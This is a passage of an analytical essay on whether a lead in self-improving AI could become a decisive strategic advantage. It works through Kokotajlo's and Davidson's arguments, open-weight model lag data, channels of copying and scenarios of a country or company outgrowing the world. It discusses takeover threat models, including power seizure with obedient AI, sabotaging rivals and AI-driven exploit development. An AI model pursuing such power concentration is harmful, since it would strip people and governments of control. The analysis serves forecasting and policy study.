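He then had to explain how one project could hold such a lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. In his model, every project can use all the public ideas plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has the most ideas, even if everyone else together discovers far more. He gave two reasons why the secrets might stay secret. First, people leak and spy at human speed, which wouldn't rise 10 to 100 times along with the pace of technology. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb. Second, the leader wouldn't have to sell its inventions to survive, since investors and parent companies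 fund AI laboratories through years of losses. DeepMind was then losing roughly a billion dollars a year.

Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed. Kokotajlo answered that technology leaks much more from a whole economy than from one company.

In his sketch, the leading companies "go quiet". The best of them is a year ahead, and leaks cut its lead to six months halfway through. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals 5 to 50 years, and the lower part of that range is well short of the 30 he thinks necessary. The historical comparison also overstates the advantage, because a country 30 years ahead would have had better ships, guns, factories and medicine all at once, while an AI company ahead in software would still have to turn it into things that win wars.

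### The mistake

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) describes a mistake Kokotajlo found in his own argument that the lead would last. He had treated a lead in secret ideas as if it were a lead in time. Many readers had attacked the claim, but he says none of them found the real problem.

Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that the follower lacks. If the follower picks up 100 ideas a year, it is three years behind. If progress then speeds up tenfold, the follower picks up 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas put it about four months behind. Even if the leader's advantage doubled to 600 ideas meanwhile, its lead would still fall from three years to about seven months.

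It also helps to measure a decisive lead in ideas. At 100 ideas a year, a 30-year lead is 3,000 ideas. If everything speeds up tenfold, that becomes a three-year lead, which looks much more attainable, but it is still 3,000 ideas and the leader is still 300 ahead. Kokotajlo had shortened the lead the leader needed from 30 years to three, but had not made the same adjustment to its existing lead, which shrinks from three years to about four months.

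If every project works entirely from its own secrets, the leader's hoard of secret ideas does keep pace with the speed-up. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating along a highway on-ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them increases, but the second car is still three seconds behind when they reach the highway. The projects likewise follow the same path, so a three-year lead would still be three years after a tenfold speed-up, and would grow to 3,000 ideas. His original argument would then work.

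In practice, projects also learn from public research. Kokotajlo supposes that the leader makes only 10% of its discoveries in-house and gets the other 90% from public sources. This is like a strong wind pushing both cars and providing 90% of the leader's acceleration. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

With the numbers above, the follower learns 1,000 ideas a year after the speed-up, while the leader's own researchers find 100. To be three years ahead again, the leader needs 2,700 more secrets, which would take its researchers at least 27 years to find. Kokotajlo writes that holding a three-year lead through the speed-up would be "almost as hard as growing a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead" in the twentieth century.

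Whether a head start lasts therefore depends heavily on how much of the research is public. When a leader relies on conference papers, open-source code and methods its rivals discovered, those rivals benefit from the same work. The time lead lasts longer if laboratories stop publishing and AI does the research in secret, which is roughly what happens in *AI 2027*.

### If one firm does 30% of the research

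Kokotajlo kept part of the conclusion. He suggested that if a single corporation did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. He didn't calculate this, but a rough calculation is easy.

Suppose that a firm always produces a share *s* of the world's new ideas and keeps them secret, while everyone else publishes. The follower then has a fraction 1 − *s* of what the leader has, so

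$$\text{capability lead} = \frac{1}{1-s} \qquad \text{time lead} = D\,\log_2\frac{1}{1-s}$$

where *D* is the time that the total stock of ideas takes to double. At 30%, the leader has 1.43 times as many ideas as the follower, and its time lead is about half a doubling. If ideas double every year, that is six months. If they double every month, it is about two weeks. At 10%, the lead is only 0.15 of a doubling.

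According to Forethought, countries in recent history have doubled their output about every 30 years, so Kokotajlo's 30-year lead is worth roughly one doubling. A firm with 30% of the research would gain a lead of about half a doubling, and it would need 50% to gain a full one. This calculation treats every idea as equally useful and keeps the firm's share fixed. If having more ideas made the firm better at finding new ones, its share would rise and Kokotajlo could be right.

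He gave another reason for worry that doesn't depend on research shares. A company might take over the United States government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery" without having to fight it, and small groups have often gained control of large ones.

Commenters on the *Review* disagreed about how much the correction weakened the argument. One argued that it changes the size of the lead but not the main claim. Kokotajlo agreed that a gradual takeoff can still produce a decisive advantage, but he thought his core argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion. The more projects a takeoff is spread across, the harder it is for any of them to gain a decisive advantage.

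Another commenter asked whether the ability to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". The commenter was probably right, since a war between two countries depends on what each can do at the time. The lead in time is the right measure of whether the follower will ever reach the leader's current level, but what the leader can do to the follower before then depends on the lead in capability.

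A third commenter argued that if technology speeds up and spying doesn't, a company can build up far more secrets before the first one leaks. Kokotajlo thought this would certainly matter but wasn't sure it would be enough to offset the automatic shrinking. He predicted only that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in the past.

Researchers who take up a new capability make the easy discoveries quickly and then slow down, so different projects might be far ahead in different skills at different times. In an exchange about this, Kokotajlo agreed to some extent, but suspected that these spurts of progress might average out if taking over the world required many skills at once.

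### When the paths differ

The proof that the time lead stays constant assumes that both laboratories have the same *f* and that *f* does not depend on the other laboratory. The first assumption fails if one laboratory has more computing power or better researchers, and the second fails if the follower learns from the leader.

Suppose the follower starts six months late but moves twice as fast at every level of capability. It catches up in month 12, whatever the shape of growth, because it needs only six months for what took the leader twelve. A follower that is only 10% faster needs until month 66. In general, a follower that starts *L* months late and is *s* times as fast catches up after *sL*/(*s* − 1) months. An explosion that lasts a year would be over long before the 10% faster follower caught up. A small speed advantage also makes little difference for the leader in that time. If the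 leader is 10% faster, its six-month lead grows to only 7.2 months over a year of progress. If it is twice as fast, the lead grows to 18 months.

A short lead grows long or disappears only if one side moves much faster than the other. Extra compute may not add that much speed. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, so a late starter would need four times the leader's chips to catch up within the year. If that is right, weak returns to extra chips would also limit what the leader gains from having more of them.

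In a 2025 comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo imagined Israel entering an intelligence explosion six months before the United States, with 5% of the world's compute, while the United States had more than ten times as much. He withdrew the example immediately because he thought the United States, with so much more compute, would catch up pretty fast.

Growing compute can also shorten a lead while nobody's AI is improving. In Gan's model, the leader and the follower both pause, so the capability gap is frozen. At the start of the pause, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months, because it has kept adding chips.

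Talent probably matters more before AI research is automated than after. Kokotajlo says a reputation as the leader helps attract good people and investment, and a popular product may bring in useful data. Once AI does the research, the workforce depends mostly on how good the AI is and how many chips there are to run it. RAND, a policy research organization, models a leader and a follower with separate gaps in the quality of their technology, how intensively they deploy it and how much hardware they have, so a country can be ahead on one and behind on another.

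#### Learning from the leader

Gan's follower has two sources of progress. Its own research adds a certain amount each month, and copying closes a fixed share *δ* of the gap. Let *v* be the leader's speed and *a* the speed of the follower's own research. The gap then widens by *v* − *a* each month and narrows by *δ* times its size. A bigger gap gives the follower more to copy, so the gap settles at (*v* − *a*)/*δ*. If *v* is below *a*, that figure is negative, and the follower overtakes. Dividing the settled gap by the leader's speed gives the lead in time:

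$$\text{time lead} = \frac{1}{\delta}\left(1 - \frac{a}{v}\right)$$

Gan sets *δ* at 10.6% a month. At that rate, a follower that did no research of its own would end up at most 9.4 months behind a leader whose progress was steady or accelerating, however fast the leader moved. The follower would never catch up as long as the leader kept advancing.

This result depends on copying working equally well however far behind a project is. The obvious objection is Bostrom's point that a project can fall too far behind to use the leader's ideas. The 10.6%, like Gan's other numbers, comes from fitting a scenario.

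Under the formula, the argument about leaks matters because the size of the head start depends on whether copying speeds up along with research. If research on both sides becomes ten times as fast and copying doesn't, the time lead stays the same and the capability gap becomes ten times as large. If copying also becomes ten times as fast, the time lead falls to a tenth and the capability gap stays the same.

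Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought post, argued about this in the comments. Kokotajlo said that people in other countries would still take months or years to reverse-engineer a new product. If the leader was progressing at 100 times normal speed, the copy would be obsolete before anyone finished it. Like Bostrom, he also expected spying to yield little once AIs had replaced the staff. Davidson replied that there was no reason for invention to speed up more than imitation, since the imitator starts with clues. He also thought products and publications spread more knowledge than spies do.

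Kokotajlo had assumed that one country had superintelligent AI and the rest had only human engineers, while Davidson had assumed AI on both sides. Kokotajlo then agreed that if other countries had their own superintelligent workforce, copying might speed up almost as much as invention.

That left the question of how useful slightly older AI would be. Kokotajlo used *AI 2027* as a guide. In that scenario, when AI makes the leader's research on algorithms 100 times as fast, a project six months behind doesn't yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. It would copy faster than people could, but much more slowly than the leader invents. Davidson accepted that copying might well be too slow in a takeoff that steep, but pointed out that once the software explosion ended, the follower would have AI about as good as the leader's. Kokotajlo answered that the leader would have used the intervening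 months to build an enormous industrial advantage. At that point in the exchange, they no longer disagreed about whether the follower's AI would catch up.

Trade also keeps countries from following the same growth path, because those that trade grow partly on each other's output. Forethought estimates that the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it cut itself off from trade during explosive growth and everyone had the same AI, other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it.

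A follower learns from the leader most suddenly by stealing its model. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a huge capability lead is unlikely while well-funded states can steal a model's trained parameters, provided that the thief is skilled enough to use and improve the model. In the explosive example, a follower that stole the leader's model at *t* = 0.99 would raise its capability from 9 to 100 overnight. It would have reached 100 in five weeks anyway, so the theft would save it only that long. A follower several years behind would save years.

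## Measure the present lead and how fast rivals copy

Copying saves a follower more time the further behind it is, so it helps to know how far behind today's followers are. Researchers usually test a follower's new model, then look up when one of the leaders' models first scored as high. The time between the two models is the follower's lag, the backward measure of a lead.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka applied this method to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He counted back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day the public could use a proprietary model with the same score. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. Counting back from December 3 instead gives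 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on that date.

A lag grows by one day every day until the follower releases something new, and then it drops. Kimi's lag grew by almost half between November 4 and December 3, from 64 days to 93, though Kimi didn't get any worse. Comparing figures from articles published on different dates can mislead, so it is safer to compare lags on the day the follower releases its model. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3, this year's predecessor to K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind.

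Several other groups have made similar comparisons with different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists Epoch's own findings since early 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give figures for October that also cover only hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has an interest in reporting a small gap.

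| Source | Ability | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
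| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 3 months |

All of these lags are shorter than a year, and they are for open-weight models. The leader's nearest follower is often another company that keeps its weights private, and it can be only weeks behind.

Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so open models' lag of 4.4 months means closed models handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. It estimates that the length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. I wouldn't rely on that forecast, since a small change in either rate would change the date a lot, but the estimates are evidence against the idea that the gap can only grow.

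### Long jobs and sudden jumps

Hacking is one of the skills that would matter most to a leader who wanted to act against rivals, and open-weight models are further behind on it than on general ability. On AISI's set of 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. But one would expect a longer lag on long jobs if small differences in reliability add up over many steps.

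AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models were catching up. But it warned that this might not continue. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and nobody knew how quickly open models would match them.

In the October figures, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index. GPT-5.5 had scored 162 and Mythos Preview 165. So after six months, the best open-weight model had nearly matched GPT-5.5 and was further behind Mythos Preview, while the leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

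### Tests that models have seen before

A follower can look closer than it is if it tunes its models to well-known tests or trains them on text that happens to contain the answers. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 tests, eight of which use data the public can't see. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

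Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, found a similar difference when it rebuilt its index of general ability on October 27. It moved 60% of the index onto tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12, though neither model had changed. Harder questions may explain some of the increase, because Artificial Analysis also dropped several old tests and replaced others. Kimi K3.1 Pro still came first on one of the nine tests, a set of tasks that models complete by typing commands.

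Changing the tests can also change who leads. On September 30, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Four weeks later, on the new index, Argon scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.

### First place changes hands

The lead in Artificial Analysis' new Intelligence Index passed from Anthropic to Google and back within three weeks. On October 27, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. The next day Google took first place with 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). By November 17, Anthropic was first again with Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI was second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). On November 18, Google released its fourth model in seven weeks and came third.

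Google had recently been far behind. Before Argon, it had gone more than seven months without releasing a proprietary model above its smaller Flash class, and the last one scored 23 points lower than Argon on the index in use at the time. Mantell and Stewart report that Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index. Raschka dates Fable 5.1's release to around September 1, so Google reached that level about four weeks later with Argon's limited release, or about six weeks later with its public release on October 13.

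This is strong evidence that no company has a permanent lead now. It is weaker evidence about what happens after AI takes over the research, which is the period the claim covers. But it does help us estimate how big a lead the first company would start with. If the leading companies reached the point where AI takes over in their present order, they would probably reach it weeks apart.

### Private models and price

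These comparisons use release dates, but a company can have a model long before releasing it. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Followers also have models before they release them. Artificial Analysis tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 27, eight days before Moonshot released the weights, which reduces the model's 64-day lag to at most 56 days.

Companies earn money by releasing their best models, so for now release delays are probably too short to make public scores a poor measure of the lead. In an intelligence explosion, the leader would have more reason to keep its best model for its own research and sell a weaker one. Public scores would then understate the lead during the period when it mattered most.

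Scores also depend on how much is spent per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 points on Artificial Analysis's index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much. That 23-point difference is almost twice the 12-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task, according to Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Google's model scores four points lower and costs $6.44, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Part of Anthropic's lead therefore comes from its customers' willingness to pay for a slower and more expensive model. A comparison at equal cost might give a different leader.

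AISI found even larger cost differences in hacking tests. At advertised prices, one long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but someone who can make about 70 attempts for the price of one may not need the best model.

### How DeepSeek caught up with o1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, and that o1 did better the longer it trained and the longer it thought. It did not publish the details of the method. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

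The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview, which matches Raschka's figure. OpenAI didn't release the full version of o1 until December 5, so the lag measured from that release was 46 days. DeepSeek reported that R1 did about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and programming.

DeepSeek could move quickly because it already had a good model to start from. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek V3 had roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on a combined set of tests. R1 is V3 with further training. DeepSeek and everyone else learned from OpenAI's launch that this further training was worth paying for.

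DeepSeek then disclosed much more than OpenAI had, releasing R1's weights and a paper that explained the method. The researchers gave the model problems whose answers a computer could check and rewarded it for getting them right. The model learned to reason longer and more carefully without people writing examples of such reasoning. DeepSeek also trained much smaller models on R1's written reasoning, and they gained a good deal of its skill.

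Others reproduced parts of this within days. A group at Berkeley got a tiny model to develop similar reasoning on a number puzzle for about $30 of computing. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, started a public project to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek hadn't released. By January 31 Epoch AI had published an analysis of how DeepSeek trained R1, describing the model as rivaling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

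OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which its terms of use forbid. If so, that could help explain why V3 was so good. It would explain DeepSeek's reasoning ability less well, because o1's users never saw the raw reasoning that a rival would have wanted to copy.

R1 was probably close to the best case for a follower, because the missing idea was simple, the extra training was cheap, and DeepSeek had the base model ready. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the time of R1, so it has been wider since. OpenAI had also already shown test results for its next reasoning model, o3, on December 20, a month before R1 came out. It released o3 in April.

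### Five ways that methods spread

**Publication** reaches the most people. It includes papers, released weights and product launches. A launch can help rivals even if the company explains nothing, as o1's did. The leading laboratories publish much less about their methods than they used to, but they can't easily stop announcing results, because customers and investors want to see them.

**Staff who move to a rival** bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run from breaking down. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic's model now ranks above OpenAI's. A laboratory can pay people to stay, or split up the work so that each person knows only part of it, but splitting up the work also slows its own research. California, where most leading American laboratories have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most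 agreements that bar people from joining a competitor.

**Training on a rival's outputs**, also called distillation, means collecting a model's answers and training another model to imitate them. It is cheap and works well for skills that show up in the answers, but the follower needs access to the rival's model and can learn only from what it reveals. A leader can hide the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did, watch for customers who seem to be harvesting answers in bulk, or refuse to sell its best model to anyone, which would be the most effective option and the most expensive.

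**Stealing a model** immediately gives the thief all of its capabilities, but not the methods for building the next one, although a model good enough to do AI research could help find them. Strict limits on who can access the weights can make theft harder, but they also hinder the developer's own staff. If a company releases its weights, every rival can start from that model the same day.

**Reverse engineering hardware** is much slower. Taking a chip apart can show a competitor what it looks like, but making one takes special machines, special materials and years of practice. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson thinks that ASML protects its secrets by keeping them on machines with no internet connection and in the heads of its staff, and that even a superintelligent AI that hired ASML's suppliers would need months to match it. A country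 that is behind in AI and wants to make its own chips faces the same obstacles.

### Could an all-AI laboratory keep its secrets?

Several of these channels depend on people, so they might close if people stopped doing the research. Kokotajlo expected spying to yield little for this reason in his 2025 exchange with Davidson. He wrote that once AI did all the work, no humans would know the important secrets, and the leader could stop its AIs from leaking much more easily than anyone can stop an industry of people. He was also fairly confident that a country further into the intelligence explosion would be much harder to hack.

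Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he thought products and publications mattered more. His example was o1, which OpenAI had both sold and published about. A leading company would also want to sell abroad, where much of the money is, and each sale gives buyers something to study. He thought preventing this would take a large, coordinated effort to keep the leader's technology at home.

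How hard it would be for rivals to copy the leading technology depends on how many leaders there are. If two American projects were nearly level, Davidson argued, competition could push them to sell good AI to foreign companies, such as German ones, which could use it to copy American technology. A single project that had invented the technology itself would have strong reason to stop its customers from doing that. Kokotajlo expected the single project to keep its best AI in house and sell its second best, and he thought everyone else's AI would be far worse than either.

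At the moment the world looks more like Davidson's case. Three companies have models within four points of each other on Artificial Analysis's index, and all three sell them. The number of people who know the secrets is also not close to zero, since people are still involved in most of Google DeepMind's code changes. Kokotajlo's argument may well be right for a later stage, when a single project is well ahead and needs neither staff nor customers. But secrecy would then protect a large lead that the project already had, and wouldn't explain how the project got it.

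An all-AI laboratory would also be easier to steal from in one respect, because a thief who copied the model would get the whole staff, while a spy in an ordinary company learns what a few people know.

The two had also disagreed about how quickly a follower could copy a finished product. AI has already sped up at least one kind of reverse engineering. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, a model six or seven months behind the leaders, studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that hadn't yet reached users. Without human help, it worked out from the fixes how to attack six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Software is an easy case, though, because the AI can test its guesses on a computer, which nobody can do with a chip factory.

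### Chips limit what a follower can do with a copy

A follower that copies all of a leader's methods still needs computing power to use them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

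A rough calculation shows how much copying might be narrowing the gap. If quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, as Gan assumes, a country with a seventh of the leader's computing power would do its own research at about 37% of the leader's speed. Without copying, it would fall about seven and a half months further behind every year. Chinese open-weight models are three to seven months behind in total, depending on the test.

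Solving Gan's formula for the speed of copying shows how fast a follower must close the gap to hold a given lag. A follower at 37% of the leader's speed has to close about 21% of the gap each month to stay three months behind, or about 10% to stay six and a half months behind. Gan's figure is 10.6%, near the bottom of that range.

These numbers depend on the assumption that national shares of computing power reflect what each laboratory has for research. But several American companies split the American share and use much of it to serve customers, and Chinese companies can rent computers abroad. If the real gap in research compute is smaller than the national shares suggest, the follower needs less copying to keep from falling further behind.

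Export controls would have more effect once AI did the research, because the number of AI workers would depend on the number of chips. A thief who stole the leader's model but had a seventh of the leader's chips could run only about a seventh as many copies. A shortage of chips could therefore keep a follower behind even if every secret leaked. But the controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which could remove the limit over several years.

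### Signs that leads are lengthening

The evidence so far is mixed. Epoch AI measured an average lag on general ability of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. In hacking, AISI found that the lag had shortened by mid-2026. Epoch AI's October figure is at the long end of AISI's range, but the two groups use different tests.

The lag could grow for two reasons. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which makers of downloadable models mostly don't see. It also predicts that the long-run outcome will depend on revenue, since companies that earn more from AI can invest more in it. Neither advantage requires self-improving AI, and a rival with enough users and money could gain both.

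Anyone who tracks leads could watch for these changes:

- **Followers take longer to repeat a specific ability.** DeepSeek needed 130 days after the preview of o1. Open-weight models had not matched the hacking score of Mythos Preview after six months. If the next few big advances took rivals nine months and then a year, that would be much better evidence than a gap on a general index.
- **One company keeps first place while its rivals release new models.** The result should hold on private tests and at similar cost. Anthropic has had the top score since November, which is far too short a time to count.
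- **Companies keep their best models private for longer.** Outsiders can't see this from release dates. Companies would have to publish the date on which each internal model first reached a given score, or show it to a government tester.
- **The lag grows in months.** A growing gap in points isn't enough.
- **The lag keeps growing after followers get more chips.** If a follower closes much of the gap in computing power and still falls further behind, then the leader has probably found a way to keep its methods to itself.

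## Ask what could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one

Even a leader that keeps all its methods secret will eventually run out of ways to improve its software. Followers will then catch up, unless the leader has used its months ahead to get something they can't copy, such as factories, mines or control of a government.

Kokotajlo and Davidson's 2025 argument about followers copying the leader was mostly about how fast an economy run by AI could build robots and factories. In the comments on the Forethought post, Davidson wrote that if industrial growth came after the software explosion and took years, followers would have years to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the software explosion and the industrial growth to overlap. He thought that by the time followers had closed a six-month gap in AI, the leader would already own more than half of the world's economy, counting only the parts that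 matter for further growth, and could cut everyone else off.

### Outgrowing the world

Davidson wrote the post to ask whether a country could come to dominate without attacking anyone, just by growing. Today a country can't turn extra output directly into extra workers. If AI could do all human work, including physical work, it could, because it could spend the output on chips and robots. These would produce more output, which would pay for more chips and robots. Davidson represents this with the equation

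$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start and *k* sets the speed. The growth rate at any moment is *kY*, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Most economists, as Davidson says, don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

In a footnote, Forethought considers two countries whose economies follow the same accelerating path, one of them 50% bigger than the other. At today's growth rate of 3% a year, the bigger economy is about 14 years ahead, and that gap in years stays the same as growth speeds up. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the bigger economy is 128 times the size of the other and makes up more than 99% of their total. But if the path flattened at that point, the smaller economy would catch up 14 years later.

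That example leaves out trade, which ties countries' growth together. A country that wants to outgrow the rest has to stop trading with them, or trade only on terms that keep it ahead. Davidson concludes that this strategy works only for a country or trading bloc with more than half of the world's output, because otherwise the other countries could form a bigger bloc.

He thinks the leader in AI could plausibly come to produce more than half of the world's output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would go from a quarter of the total to about 73%. With the same rise, China would go from about a fifth to two-thirds. The comparison is generous, because a country that starts with a small share can multiply it much more easily than one that starts with a quarter. But the United States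 and its allies together already produce more than half.

Starting with just over half of the world's output is a weak position, though. Under Davidson's equation, a bloc that starts with 51% has to grow about 2,400-fold to reach 99%. Starting from 60%, it has to grow about 200-fold, and from 72%, about 60-fold. (The factor is 98*F*/(*L* − *F*), where *L* and *F* are the starting shares of the bloc and of everyone else.) If growth reaches a limit before the bloc gets that far, the others catch up while they still have a sizable share of output.

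Davidson then considers whether any country could do without trade. No country can make advanced chips alone, for example. He supposes that a sudden break would cut every country's output to a third. Each country's share of the total would stay the same, so a leader with more than half would still outgrow the others. The leader could also cut its trade ties gradually, or threaten to leave to get a better deal. If output doubled every few weeks, a few weeks of slower growth would matter little.

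This depends on the break reducing everyone's output by the same proportion. If American output fell to a third of its previous level and nobody else's fell, even a 72% share would drop to 46%, and the rest of the world could outgrow the United States.

#### Why the leader's own companies get in the way

Davidson finds fairly convincing the objection that others would copy the leader's technology. To outgrow the world, a government would have to block many foreign sales of that technology, even though those sales would make the country richer in the short run. Individual companies have no reason to hold back. When an American firm sells a new technology to a German one, both gain, and the rest of the German economy learns something too. The harm from that learning falls on the United States as a whole, not on the American firm.

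The sales would also be very hard to resist. AI supplies thinking, but production also needs workers, machines and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI to tell German workers how to use German factories to make robots, which would then build the next generation of robots there. So even if the United States had a big lead in AI, most of the new physical technology could be in other countries, whose governments could tax it.

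Kokotajlo replied that Europeans once built factories, mines and railroads all over Africa, the Americas and India, often through trade, and that this didn't stop Europe from dominating. Davidson found the analogy "chilling". It is a good reminder that a factory's location doesn't determine who controls it. But the colonial powers had armies to protect what they owned abroad, so the analogy is weaker evidence that a country could come to dominate through growth alone.

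Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He can imagine two ways this could happen. A small group might seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI to run the government and the economy. Or the United States and its allies might extend today's controls on chip exports to keep advanced AI from authoritarian countries. In both cases, the first country to build self-improving AI keeps its lead only if a government spends years enforcing it.

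A bloc that succeeded would also set a dangerous precedent for its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of the country from breaking away. The second reply is stronger, because allies who share only an ideology have no common government to stop any of them from leaving.

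Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment objected to the word "dominance" for a different reason. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't impose its will on either, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that the post had overlooked this. So a country could produce nearly all of the world's output and still be unable to coerce a small rival that has nuclear weapons.

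### Could a single company do it?

Davidson also asks whether one company could outgrow the world, which he thinks is unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would need to start with a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might automate AI research first, then keep its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favorable regulation or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all the thinking that goes into production, since AI would do far more of it than people.

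It would still need machines and buildings. The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, which Davidson gets by multiplying $100 trillion of yearly output by four. He generously supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has another nine months before a rival's AI catches up. If its robots and factories could build copies of themselves every month, then

$$\$1\text{ trillion} \times 2^9 = \$512\text{ trillion}$$

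which is more than everyone else has. But Davidson expected robots and factories to take about a year to double at first. At that speed, nine months would turn $1 trillion into only $1.7 trillion.

Davidson later became less skeptical, after a commenter pointed out that the company would have much better AI by the end of the software explosion, so its factories would double faster. The first doubling could also take a little over two months if later ones sped up quickly enough. He then thought the most plausible scenario was a six-month lead, about $250 billion of capital and a doubling time that starts at one month and keeps falling. The company would pass $400 trillion in that time only if each doubling took about 13% less time than the one before, and he still thought it probably wouldn't.

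By the same arithmetic, a country would need much less growth, because it starts closer to owning half of all capital. The table shows how fast the leader's capital has to double for it to own more than everyone else combined by the end of its lead, assuming nobody else's capital grows in the meantime.

| Starting position | Doublings needed | Doubling time with a six-month lead | Doubling time with a two-year lead |
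|---|---|---|---|
| Country with a quarter of the world's capital | 1.6 | 3.8 months | 15 months |
| Company with $1 trillion | 8.6 | 3 weeks | 2.8 months |
| Company with $250 billion | 10.6 | 17 days | 2.3 months |

With Davidson's first estimate of a one-year doubling time, a large country would succeed if it stayed ahead for two years but not if it stayed ahead for only six months. The company would fail in both cases. The leading American laboratories are now only weeks apart, so one of them would need a much longer lead to succeed by any of these calculations.

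The leader would also need other companies to cooperate. Davidson thinks the fastest way to build better chip machines would be to combine the leader's AI with what ASML already knows. But ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the second-best AI company instead. Kokotajlo answered that a company with superintelligent AI could hack ASML, buy it, hire away its staff or bribe its board. He also put the chance that such an AI could go from theory to tiny self-copying machines in under three months at between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5%.

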